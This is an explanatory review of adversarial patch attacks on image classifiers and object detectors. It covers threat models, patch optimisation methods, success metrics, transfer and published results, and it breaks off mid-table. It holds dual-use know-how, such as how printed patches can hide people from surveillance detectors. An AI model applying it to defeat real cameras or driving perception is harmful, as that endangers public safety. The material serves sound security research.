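# Adversarial patch attacks on image classifiers and object detectors: threat models, and one patch compared with several

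## What is an adversarial patch, and why can a small region change what a model reports?

An adversarial patch is a localised region of an image whose pixels an attacker replaces freely to change a computer vision model's output. The attacker can paste the patch into an image file, or print it and stick it on something that a camera will photograph. An image classifier returns one label for the whole image, such as "banana", while an object detector returns a labelled rectangle for each object it finds. A patch covering a few per cent of the image can make a classifier return the wrong label, and a patch on a person's clothing can make a detector miss that person.

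### Faint changes everywhere, free changes in one place

Research on fooling neural networks with altered images began with changes that people could hardly see. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a label they had chosen. For an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, this meant finding the change $r$ with the smallest $\|r\|_2$ for which the network gives $x+r$ the chosen label. They made AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, label a varied set of photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of about 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and the term still usually implies a small change. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from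 Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, defines an adversarial example by its small distance from a natural image.

A perturbation of this kind changes all the pixels, each by very little. With a patch the attacker changes few pixels and accepts no limit on how far each one moves, apart from the range that a pixel can hold. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, write the patched image as

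$$x' = (1-p)\odot x + p\odot x''$$

where $p$ is a mask with the value 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, $x''$ holds the content of the patch, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the mask the image stays exactly as it was. Inside, nothing of the original survives. What limits the attacker is the size of the mask, the patch budget: the number of pixels, or the share of the image or object, that the attacker may replace.

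Patches are of interest largely because an attacker can put one on a physical surface as a sticker, whereas changing every pixel's value by one or two steps practically requires access to the image file. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* that cameras have trouble capturing faint changes spread over a whole scene, so attackers often make physical attacks visible.

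*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced this form of the attack with a printed sticker. Placing the sticker on a table beside a banana changed a classifier's output from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. Earlier attacks used printed spectacle frames against face recognition and stickers against stop-sign classifiers, but each was made for one face or one sign, whereas Brown and colleagues optimised a single pattern for use in any scene.

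### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a block of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The classifiers in the early patch studies were convolutional networks. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, so a high sum marks a place where the pattern in the weights occurs. The network stacks many layers of convolutions, each working on the output of the one before, and usually sets negative sums to zero between layers.

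The layers of ResNet-50, a standard network, gradually reduce a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each holding a long list of numbers called features. The receptive field of a cell is the part of the image that can affect it. Every convolution wider than one pixel enlarges this field. Xiang and colleagues report that it reaches 483 by 483 pixels in the last layer of ResNet-50, which is larger than the image.

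Pooling then averages the 49 cells into a single list of features, and a final layer of weights turns that list into one score $z_i$ for each class. The softmax function converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the class with the largest share becomes the label. Because the averaging and the final layer are both linear, Xiang and colleagues can score each cell first and average afterwards without changing the class scores. Each cell's score for a class therefore measures the evidence that cell adds for or against it.

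An attacker who has the network's weights finds harmful pixel values by computing gradients, as its makers did to train it. For each weight, training software computes how much the loss (a number for how wrong the output is) would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the slopes for the pixel values instead. This list, called the gradient with respect to the input, shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and by how much.

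Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, needed only one step along it. They moved every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its slope:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Here $J$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the resulting perturbation. A shift the size of the last bit of an 8-bit pixel changed the label that GoogLeNet, another classifier, gave to a photograph. A patch attack can follow the same slopes over many steps, changing only the pixels inside the mask, without the limit $\epsilon$ on how far each pixel can change.

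Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such tiny shifts are enough. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the right direction moves the output by $\epsilon m n$. This total grows with the number of inputs, even though each individual shift stays the same size. The same arithmetic suggests why a large change to a small region can have an effect similar to that of a small change everywhere. Suppose a patch covers 3% of the pixels and can move each one by half its range on average. The output then moves by $0.03 \times 0.5 \times mn = 0.015mn$, nearly four times what a shift of 1/255 on every pixel achieves. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because deep networks are not linear and the weights under the patch may be smaller than average.

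### One cell against forty-eight

A toy example makes the role of pooling clearer. Call the score of the true class minus the score of its strongest rival the margin; the classifier is right as long as the margin is positive. Suppose that the classifier averages evidence over a 7 by 7 grid and that each clean cell adds 1 to the total, so that the total is 49 and the average is 1. A patch now controls exactly one cell, which contributes $v$. The margin becomes

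$$\frac{48+v}{49}$$

and it turns negative only when $v$ falls below −48.

One cell has to outweigh 48 others, which is possible because ordinary networks do not clip each cell's contribution to the margin. The step between layers removes negative values but lets positive ones grow, and a very large positive feature, multiplied by a weight that favours the rival class, makes a very large negative contribution. Pixel values stop at 0 and 1, so contributions have a finite ceiling, but nothing in the design keeps it near the values that clean images produce. Averaging the cells then carries the extreme value into the result, as one very large entry shifts the mean of a column of figures. If the network clipped every contribution to between −1 and 1, an attacker would need 25 of the 49 cells.

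The most important omission in this simplification is that receptive fields overlap, so a patch rarely affects only one cell. This helps the attacker because, if the patch controls $k$ cells equally, each needs to fall only below $-(49-k)/k$, which is about −3.1 for 12 cells.

Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the pixels in 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The share of cells whose own scores pointed to a wrong class rose from 59.9% to 84.4%. That 24.5-point rise would be about 12 cells in a grid of 49. The network misclassified 99.9% of the patched images. The patches also tended to produce extremely large scores for the wrong class in some cells, so the attack worked through both the number of cells it affected and the size of their scores.

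Well over half the cells pointed to a wrong class even before the attack, so real cells do not each contribute exactly 1, and the margin a patch has to overcome is probably smaller than in the toy example. But a small margin can't fully explain the attack's success. On ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet, only 15.3% of clean cells were wrong, and a 3% patch still raised that to 56.4% and defeated the network on 99.1% of images.

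The 483-pixel figure overstates how much of the image strongly affects a cell. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a pixel's influence on a cell in many cases follows a bell curve around the centre of the field, so only a fraction of the nominal area has much effect. A patch near the edge of a cell's field therefore has little effect on that cell.

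Brown and colleagues had suggested, but did not test, that a patch works because it is more salient to the network than any real object. A training photograph may contain several things but carries one label, so the network has to learn to pick out the most salient item. The large local scores that Xiang and colleagues found fit this explanation fairly well, if "salient" means "produces very large values in the patch's cells".

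Vision transformers, the other main family of networks, divide the image into squares of, say, 16 by 16 pixels and turn each square into a list of numbers called a token. (The literature also calls these squares patches, with no adversarial meaning.) A mechanism called attention then updates each token with a weighted average over all the tokens, using weights computed from the tokens themselves. An attacker can therefore influence the weights as well as the values being averaged. One token can take nearly all the weight, whereas plain pooling fixes each cell's weight at 1/49. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes adversarial patches as working this way, by increasing the attention weight that the patch's token receives when other tokens are updated.

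*Give Me Your Attention* (2022) reports that optimising a patch directly to draw the model's attention made attacks on transformer classifiers stronger, and attacks on the transformer detector DETR significantly stronger. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found that attention went to optimised squares but effectively not to squares with natural corruption such as noise.

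### From pixels to boxes

A detector has to report where objects are, so it cannot pool the whole grid into one answer. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) places nine candidate boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, at every position of the feature grid. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels has about 20,000 candidates. For each one, the network estimates corrections to the box's position and size and an objectness score, which is the probability that the box contains an object of any class. A second stage gives each of the most promising candidates a score for every class. One-stage detectors, such as most of the widely used YOLO family, predict boxes and classes in a single pass.

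The receptive fields are wide here as well, at 171 or 228 pixels across in the two networks that Ren and colleagues used. A patch on a person's chest can therefore lie within the receptive fields of many of the candidate boxes that cover the person, and can lower their scores. The width of these fields is a reason to doubt Brown and colleagues' expectation that a detector would report a toaster patch as one more toaster without changing its output for the rest of the scene.

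In object detection, the standard measure of how well two boxes agree is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If two squares of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by 5 pixels, they share 50 of the 150 pixels they cover, so their IoU is one third.

Detectors first use IoU to remove duplicates, since one object typically produces many overlapping candidate boxes. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) describes the usual procedure, non-maximum suppression. It discards every box with confidence below a threshold. It then keeps the most confident remaining box, deletes all others whose IoU with that box exceeds a set limit, and repeats both steps until no boxes are left to process. In Faster R-CNN, a limit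 of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 candidates before the second stage.

To hide an object from a detector that uses non-maximum suppression, an attacker has to push the scores of all the candidate boxes on that object below the confidence threshold. If only the best box falls below it, the next best is no longer removed as a duplicate and survives. Some newer detectors aim to output one box per object from the start, including DETR and the two that *YOLO26* (2026) lists as free of non-maximum suppression (YOLOv10 and YOLO26).

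IoU is also used to judge whether a detection is correct. A reported box is usually a true positive if it has the right class and an IoU above 0.5 with a real object's box. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard summary, average precision (AP), which is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. AP ranges from 0 to 1, and its mean over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP).

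Definitions of AP vary. The common COCO benchmark uses the name for a figure that is also averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, while *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines AP as precision averaged over classes at one fixed IoU threshold. Figures from different papers are comparable only when the definitions match. Missed objects and confident false boxes both lower AP, so a fall from 0.7 to 0.3 shows that a patch did damage, but without the recall figures it doesn't show whether the patch hid anyone from the detector.

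## What is the attacker assumed to want, know and control?

Whether a patch attack succeeds depends on the attacker's goal, so papers on these attacks set out a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows about the vision model, and can change. Results hold only within that threat model. A patch that hides a person from a detector whose weights the attacker knew may not work on another detector, and a defence that works against one patch may fail against two.

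### The goal

An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds with any wrong label, and a targeted attack only with the label that the attacker chose. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, express both goals through a set $t(x)$ of outputs that the attacker would accept for the image $x$. For the toaster sticker of Brown and colleagues, $t(x)$ contains only "toaster". In an untargeted attack it contains every output except the one that the model gives for the clean image. The attacker looks for the pattern $p$ that minimises

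$$\mathcal{L}(p) = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \Pr(h(\mathcal{A}(x,p)) \in t(x))]$$

where $h$ is the model, $\mathcal{A}(x,p)$ is the image with the pattern applied, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set of images. The loss falls as the model puts more probability on acceptable outputs. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a patch's targeted success rate can't exceed its untargeted rate on the same images.

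An attacker has more possible goals against a detector than against a classifier. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made a printed patch of about 40 by 40 cm that an intruder could hold in front of the body to go undetected. *DisPatch* (2025) distinguishes this kind of hiding attack from a creating attack, which makes the detector report an object that doesn't exist, such as a pedestrian on an empty road. A patch can also change an object's label. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, show a boat that was detected with 0.91 confidence but labelled a cat with 0.92 confidence once the patch was added. Nguyen and colleagues add a goal that has little to do with accuracy, which is to flood non-maximum suppression with invented boxes until the detector runs too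 slowly. However, the example they cite alters the whole image instead of using a patch.

Researchers disagree over whether hiding an object from a detector counts as a targeted attack. Nguyen and colleagues classify the patch by Thys and colleagues as targeted because the attacker wants one specific outcome, no detection, but MohajerAnsari and colleagues list the same patch as untargeted.

### Knowledge of the model

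In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, as Thys and colleagues did with the detector YOLOv2. A black-box attacker has neither, but may still learn a good deal by sending the model images and reading its outputs.

An attacker learns the most from a model's answers when they include scores. Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ColorFD*, attack detectors used to find aircraft in aerial photographs. Their method needs only the boxes, labels and confidence scores that the detector returns, and it keeps changes that lower the scores. In a label-only (or "decision-based") attack, the model returns a label without a score, so the attacker can't tell whether a change has helped unless the label changes. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023), by its own account the first study of patches under this restriction,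 reports that attacks designed for scores perform poorly without them.

An attacker who can't query the target has to rely on transfer. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes a typical case, where an attacker optimises a patch with full knowledge of one person detector and then wears it in front of unknown ones. This often fails. Thys and colleagues found that their patches did not transfer well from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN, which has a very different architecture.

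For attacks that use queries, the number of queries is part of the threat model, since a service may charge for each one or notice a large number of them. Published counts are worth checking. MohajerAnsari and colleagues report the median number of queries for their score-only attack on the detector YOLOv5 as 49 in one table and 1,079 in another, and for Faster R-CNN as 8 and 177. In both cases the larger number is exactly 22 times the smaller plus one, so the smaller probably counts rounds of the search and the larger counts calls to the detector. They compare the 49 with about 110,000 queries for an earlier attack by Lapid and colleagues and claim an advantage of over three orders of magnitude, but with 1,079 the advantage is about a hundredfold.

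The attacker may also know about a defence. *DisPatch* assumes an attacker who has the detector's weights, knows how the defence works and can design an adaptive attack against it. Certified defences assume nothing about how the attacker creates the pattern. *CertMask* (2025), for example, allows any patch content at any location and assumes only that the defender knows the patch's size.

### Reach, placement and access

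The hundredfold advantage shrinks further when the attacker targets many images. MohajerAnsari and colleagues optimise an image-specific patch, so the attacker must repeat the queries for each new image. Lapid and colleagues optimise a universal patch, which can be reused without further queries. After roughly a hundred images, the universal patch needs fewer queries in total.

Nguyen and colleagues consider image-specific attacks generally more effective and universal ones the more serious threat, because a universal pattern works on new images without further access to the model. Anyone who wears a printed patch past a camera needs something close to a universal one, since the pattern can't change from frame to frame. Thys and colleagues accordingly optimised one pattern over many photographs of different people. (Nguyen and colleagues list that patch as image-specific, which doesn't fit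 the method.)

The patch's placement determines what the attacker must be able to touch. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes patches over the object, close to it and far from it. For a pedestrian, these could be a print on the coat, a sticker on a nearby lamp post and a poster across the street. A patch over the object must leave part of it visible, since no detector can find an object that is completely covered. A patch farther from the object has less effect on a detector, because a detector bases each prediction largely on the pixels around the object (*DetectorGuard*, 2021). Classifiers use the whole image, and studies of them commonly allow the patch to be anywhere in it.

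Because of this difference, papers usually state the patch budget as a share of the image for classifiers and as a share of the object for detectors. *AdvScene* (2026) uses patches that cover 20% of the target object by default, which is 1% of the image if the target is a person who fills 5% of it. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) makes the patch half as wide as the shorter side of the object's box. A square patch of that width covers 25% of a square box, but only 10% of a box two and a half times as tall as it is wide.

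Access can be digital or physical. A digital attacker writes pixel values into the image file, and the model receives them unchanged. A physical attacker controls only an object in front of the camera. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) writes the resulting image as $\mathcal{A}(x,p,\tau)$, where $\tau$ stands for the scale, rotation, viewpoint and lighting under which the camera sees the patch. The attacker chooses the patch $p$ but has little control over $\tau$, so the usual approach is to optimise $p$ for its average effect over many random values of $\tau$, a method called expectation over transformation. Many results for "physical" patches come from simulations in which software pastes a rotated and rescaled pattern into photographs, so it matters whether the patch was also printed and filmed.

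### The mask, for one patch and for several

With $m$ for the mask and $p$ for the pattern, the attacked image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p, \qquad m \in \mathcal{M}$$

This is the replacement formula from *PatchGuard* with different letters (*PatchGuard* uses $p$ for the mask). *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reverses the mask values, with 0 inside the patch and 1 outside, but the formulation is equivalent.

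The attacker's freedom depends mostly on $\mathcal{M}$, the set of allowed masks. For one square patch of side $s$ placed anywhere in an image of $W$ by $H$ pixels, $\mathcal{M}$ contains $(W-s+1)(H-s+1)$ masks. A 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 image has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions. If the attacker must put the patch in one fixed place, $\mathcal{M}$ contains a single mask.

For $k$ patches the mask is a union of $k$ such regions:

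$$m = \max(m_1, \dots, m_k)$$

The pixel-by-pixel maximum is 1 wherever at least one patch lies. Two 32 by 32 squares can be placed in about 694 million ways, including placements that overlap. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the attacker finds one mask in $\mathcal{M}$ and one pattern that together change the label. To certify an image, a defender has to prove that no mask in $\mathcal{M}$ changes the label with any pattern, and the proof does not cover masks outside $\mathcal{M}$.

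Threat models may also restrict the pattern. Guo and colleagues allow only squares of a single colour, which anyone can cut out of coloured paper. They put four squares on each aircraft, and their test set has 407 aircraft in 100 images, so an average image contains about 16 patches. $k$ can therefore mean the number of patches per object or per image. The attack by Thys and colleagues is single-patch in that each person carries one patch, but a photograph of ten people would contain ten copies.

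An experiment may also give the attacker less freedom than its threat model allows. Byrd Victorica and colleagues place the second patch as a mirror image of the first, and in their detector tests both patches have the same content. An attacker free to choose two positions and two patterns could do at least as well, and possibly much better.

### The same size each, or the same total area

A paper that moves from one patch to $k$ has to decide what happens to the patch budget. It can keep the size of each patch, so that the total area grows $k$ times, or keep the total area and divide it by $k$. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 50,176 in all, the choice has a large effect:

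| Patches | Pixels replaced | Share of image |
|---|---|---|
| One of 32 by 32 | 1,024 | 2.0% |
| Four of 32 by 32 | 4,096 | 8.2% |
| Four of 16 by 16 | 1,024 | 2.0% |

If four 32-by-32-pixel patches fool a classifier more often than one patch of that size, the cause could be their number, their spread across the image, or the fact that they replace four times as many pixels. Only a comparison with equal total area rules out the last explanation. Using patches of equal size is still sensible for testing what happens when an attacker who has one sticker puts up three more.

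Byrd Victorica and colleagues use both rules in one paper. Their detector tests keep the total area equal by comparing one patch that covers 20% of the object's box with two that cover 10% each. Their classifier tests use one, two or four patches of 32 by 32 pixels each, so the total area grows with the number of patches. *PatchCleanser* keeps the total area equal by comparing one square that covers 2% of the image with two that cover 1% each.

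If each patch is as large as the single patch, an attacker with four squares can always do at least as well as an attacker with one, because three of the squares can reproduce the pixels already there. If the total area is equal instead, this guarantee depends on the number of patches and whether they may touch. Four 16 by 16 squares placed edge to edge form a 32 by 32 square, so a threat model that lets them touch includes every single-patch attack. Two squares of half the area each can't form the larger square. If the patches must stay apart, there is no such guarantee for any number of patches $k > 1$. These comparisons are between the best possible attacks, which a real search may not find.

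Equal-area splitting, taken to the extreme, turns one 32 by 32 patch into 1,024 single pixels scattered over the image. Xiang and colleagues note in *PatchGuard* that patches far from each other come close to an $L_0$ attack, an older problem in which the attacker may change a limited number of pixels anywhere. For detectors, by contrast, *DetectorGuard* argues that several patches need to be near the object to be effective, so they are also near each other and can merge into what is practically one patch.

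### What counts as success

For a classifier, the attack success rate is the share of images to which the model gives a wrong label, or the label the attacker chose. The rate depends on which images are counted. Suppose a model misclassifies 20 of 100 clean images, and misclassifies those 20 and 20 more when every image carries a patch. The success rate is 40% of all images, but 25% of the 80 that the model classified correctly when clean. Byrd Victorica and colleagues test only images that the model classifies correctly when clean, so their success rate is of the second kind.

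Definitions for detectors differ much more:

- Byrd Victorica and colleagues call an attack effective once any box from the clean image overlaps no box in the attacked image by more than 50%.
- Guo and colleagues count objects, not images. An aircraft counts as hidden if no box of the right class reaches an IoU of 0.3 with its true box.
- MohajerAnsari and colleagues take the class that the detector reports with the highest confidence on the clean image. The highest confidence for that class anywhere in the attacked image must fall by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less.
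- Nguyen and colleagues cite an attack that counts as successful only if it suppresses every box in the image.

Two hypothetical outcomes show how much these rules differ. In the first, the image shows ten people standing well apart, and a patch hides one of them without changing the other nine detections. In the second, the image shows one person, whom the detector still reports at 0.6 confidence, but with the box shifted sideways by half its width (an IoU of one third).

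| Measure | One of ten people vanishes | A single person's box shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Byrd Victorica and colleagues | success | success |
| Guo and colleagues | 10% | 0% |
| MohajerAnsari and colleagues | failure | failure |
| Every box suppressed | failure | failure |
| AP at an IoU of 0.5 | falls from 1 to 0.9 | falls from 1 to 0 |

Counting an attack as a success if any match is lost also favours the attacker when an image contains many people. If a patch has a 10% chance of hiding each person, independently of the others, it will hide at least one person in 65% of images with ten people.

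With the shifted box, AP falls to zero although the detector has found the person. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a patch breaks one box into several fragments. No fragment matches the object well enough, so precision and recall both fall although the detector still responds to the object. For nearly all the attacks the paper lists, the reported metric is mAP on digital images.

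In real results, the ranking of attacks can depend on the measure. Guo and colleagues compare their attack on the detector YOLOv3u with two white-box attacks, AP-PA and BADEI. AP-PA is the strongest by AP, which it lowers to 0.172, compared with 0.189 for their own attack and 0.225 for BADEI. But AP-PA is the weakest by the share of aircraft hidden, at 69.5%, compared with 78.9% for their own attack and 77.2% for BADEI. The rankings can differ because only AP counts false boxes, and because a box with an IoU between 0.3 and 0.5 is a detection in one measure and an error in the other.

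A success rate also needs a baseline, because models fail without any attack. Guo and colleagues count between 1.5% and 4.7% of the aircraft in clean images as hidden, depending on the detector. *AdvScene* reports an "attack gain" beside the raw rate to isolate the failures that the patch adds. A patch of random noise is a stricter baseline, because it shows how much damage comes from just covering part of the object. Thys and colleagues used the detector's own output on clean images as the ground truth, so recall without a patch is 100% by definition. Noise lowered recall to 87.1% and their best patch lowered it to 26.5%, so covering alone could account for about 13 of the 74 percentage points lost.

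Finally, the share of objects that carry a patch limits how far an attack can lower AP. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, each person in the test images receives a patch with a probability of 0.5. Even a patch that hid every wearer would leave about half of the people detectable, so AP would stay well above zero. If everyone wore the patch, AP could fall to zero.

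## How is a patch optimised to fool an image classifier?

Most patch attacks on classifiers are variations on the method Brown and colleagues used for their toaster sticker. The method assumes white-box access and produces a universal patch with one target class.

### One pattern for many scenes

The patch starts as a block of arbitrary pixel values, and the attacker improves it in a loop:

1. Draw a few training photographs at random and, for each, a random position, scale and angle for the patch.
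2. Scale and rotate the patch accordingly and paste it into each photograph.
3. Run the classifier on the results and compute the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to "toaster".
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's pixels and move only those pixel values, each a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat with new photographs and new transformations.

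Scaling and rotation make each pixel of the pasted patch a weighted average of a few pixels of the original pattern. The gradient for the photograph's pixels therefore converts directly into a gradient for the pattern's pixels.

In symbols, the loop searches for

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\; t\sim T,\; l\sim L}\,\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the target class, and $A(p,x,l,t)$ is the photograph $x$ with the patch $p$ pasted in at location $l$ after the transformation $t$. $X$ is the set of training photographs, and the attacker draws transformations from the range $T$ and locations from the range $L$. The average $\mathbb{E}$ over all possible draws can't be computed exactly, so each pass through the loop estimates it from a few draws, and the errors tend to cancel over thousands of passes.

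Because the objective uses the logarithm of the target class's probability, the photographs where the patch still fails have the most influence on its updates. If the network gives the target class a probability $q$, the slope of $\log q$ with respect to that class's score is $1-q$. A photograph that the patch already turns into a toaster with 99% probability therefore contributes with a factor of 0.01, and one where it achieves only 1% contributes with a factor of 0.99.

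Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced this averaging under the name expectation over transformation. Faint perturbations that fooled a classifier in an image file often stopped working when the camera angle or lighting changed. By averaging over such changes, they designed colours for a 3D-printed turtle and photographed it from many viewpoints. A classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Their method penalises visible changes, but Brown and colleagues dropped that penalty inside the patch, so their patch probably has to cover a larger area to work across a wider range.

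There is no reason to expect the patch to work outside the range it was optimised for. Brown and colleagues included a printable sticker in their paper and advised keeping it within 20 degrees of upright.

Brown and colleagues tested how success depends on patch size by pasting patches at random locations in 400 test images per size. They optimised one patch jointly on five classifiers and another on a single classifier. For a black-box test, they optimised a patch on four classifiers and tried it on the fifth. An ordinary picture of a toaster, used as the control, did relatively poorly, so the optimised patch does more than resemble a toaster. Brown and colleagues give the results only as curves, but *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) puts the white-box result at about 90% success for a patch covering about 10% of the image, or 71 by 71 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The patch also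 had some effect on a third-party phone app whose model Brown and colleagues had not seen, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

### One image, one place

If the attacker knows the exact image in advance, $X$, $T$ and $L$ can each contain a single element, and the attacker then optimises the patch for that one case instead of an average over many.

Karmon and colleagues optimised patches of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the image, and placed them near the corners to avoid the main object. They also changed the loss, maximising the target class's score before softmax minus the original class's score, rather than the target's probability. The gradient of this difference doesn't fade as that probability nears 1, and they report that using it speeds up the search.

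With up to 10,000 steps per image, the network ranked the target class first in 91% of cases and misclassified the image in 98%. Its confidence in the target reached 90% in 75% or 79% of cases (the paper gives both figures). However, these patches could contain values outside the valid pixel range, which no image file can store.

The patches were also extremely brittle, because the loss only measured how well each patch worked at one position in one image. When Karmon and colleagues moved a patch by a single pixel, the network returned to the original class with high confidence. Moving a patch to another image also failed, unless they copied part of the surrounding picture with it.

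Karmon and colleagues then made universal patches of the same size by again optimising over random images and locations. Placed in the bottom right corner of 100 new images, these patches made the target class the top label in 74.1% of attempts with valid pixel values and 89% with unrestricted values. So a universal patch can succeed fairly often at 2% of the image, a fifth of the area that Brown and colleagues needed. The two tests differ in difficulty, though, because Karmon and colleagues attacked one known network without rotating or rescaling the patch, whereas Brown and colleagues averaged over five networks and a range of rotations and scales.

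The 74.1% figure also doesn't show how widely results varied between classes. Patches with valid pixel values made the classifier label bananas as baseballs 98% of the time but as volcanoes only 6% of the time. An academic gown was labelled a baseball in 18% of attempts and each of the 13 other targets in at most 2%. Karmon and colleagues suspect that a class with a distinctive local texture, such as "baseball", is easier to imitate in a small square than one that depends on the layout of a whole scene. The success rate for one target class, such as the much-used "toaster", may therefore be a poor guide to the rates for others.

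### Patches that people overlook

Brown and colleagues also tried to disguise their sticker by keeping it close to a tie-dye pattern. Karmon and colleagues report that a disguised patch needs to cover about 35% of the image, compared with 10% without the disguise. An attacker who fits the patch to one image can instead blend it into that image. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) does this in two stages for targeted attacks.

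The first stage chooses the location. For every possible position of the patch, the method adds up

$$G = \sum \frac{J_y}{\mathrm{Sens}}$$

over the pixels that the patch would cover. $J_y$ estimates how much each pixel supports the network's correct label. $\mathrm{Sens}$ estimates how easily a person would notice a change there, and is low where neighbouring pixels already vary a lot, as in grass or fur. The highest total marks a place that matters to the network and has enough texture to hide changes.

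The second stage optimises the pixels, starting from their original values. The loss rewards the target class and penalises the true class. It also penalises visible change, weighted by $\mathrm{Sens}$. Dutta and Zhang also average the gradient over red, green and blue and scale each step by the current pixel value. This multiplies all three colours by the same factor, so the pixel changes in brightness, which people notice less than a change of hue. For example, a brown pixel of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) might become (0.72, 0.36, 0.12), a lighter shade of the same brown.

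The attack was tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifiers had labelled correctly, using patches of 84 by 84 pixels (14% of the image) and "toaster" as the target class. The table compares it with four other attacks. GDPA uses a second network to generate patches, and MPGD limits each pixel's change to 16/255. Swin is a vision transformer. LPIPS is a learned estimate of how different two pictures look. It is measured here inside the patch on ResNet-50, and lower values mean a less visible patch.

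| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Swin Tiny | Swin Base | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 99.1% | 100% | 99.8% | 97.9% | 0.74 |
| Karmon and colleagues | 100% | 93.6% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.78 |
| GDPA | 93.7% | 89.2% | 83.7% | 85.1% | 0.57 |
| MPGD | 97.8% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 70.5% | 0.24 |
| IAP | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.12 |

IAP succeeds about as often as the two oldest methods, but its advantage is that people overlook it. Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people with a machine-learning background pairs of clean and attacked images side by side. The participants picked out the attacked image in 4.2% of the IAP pairs and 94.5% of the MPGD pairs. This is strong evidence because a patch is easier to spot beside the original image than it would be in use.

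The method works less well with small patches. Against Swin Base, its success rate fell from 99.4% to 72.2% when the patch was reduced to 2% of the image. Each patch is also made for a single photograph and takes about 19 seconds to compute on a powerful graphics processor, so this version of the attack suits someone who can edit image files.

IAP also bears on Brown and colleagues' idea that patches work by being salient. Dutta and Zhang used Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method for mapping which regions a network relies on, and found that the peak of the map lay outside the patch for 54% of attacked images on ResNet-50 and 81% on Swin Base. Karmon and colleagues had earlier followed gradients back from the wrong label to the right one, and in their examples much of the change fell outside the patch. Neither test quite refutes the idea, because a gradient measures how much a small further change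 would matter, and a region can contribute a very large score without being sensitive to small changes. Still, it is too simple to say that patches in general work by drawing all of the network's attention.

### Models the patch was not made for

An attacker who has to rely on transfer usually optimises on several networks at once, as Brown and colleagues did. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) turned this approach into a standard test. They optimised ten universal patches of 50 by 50 pixels (5% of the image), each for a different target class, against three older convolutional networks together. Each patch took 5,000 updates, each averaging gradients over 20 photographs and all three networks, for a total of 300,000 gradient computations. They then pasted each patch into the same 5,000 images at random positions and angles. Anyone can test a new model on the resulting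 50,000 images without optimising a patch.

They evaluated 127 models. The table shows the three networks used to make the patches and four of the others.

| Model | Used to make the patches | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, patched | Target class reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | yes | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18 | yes | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
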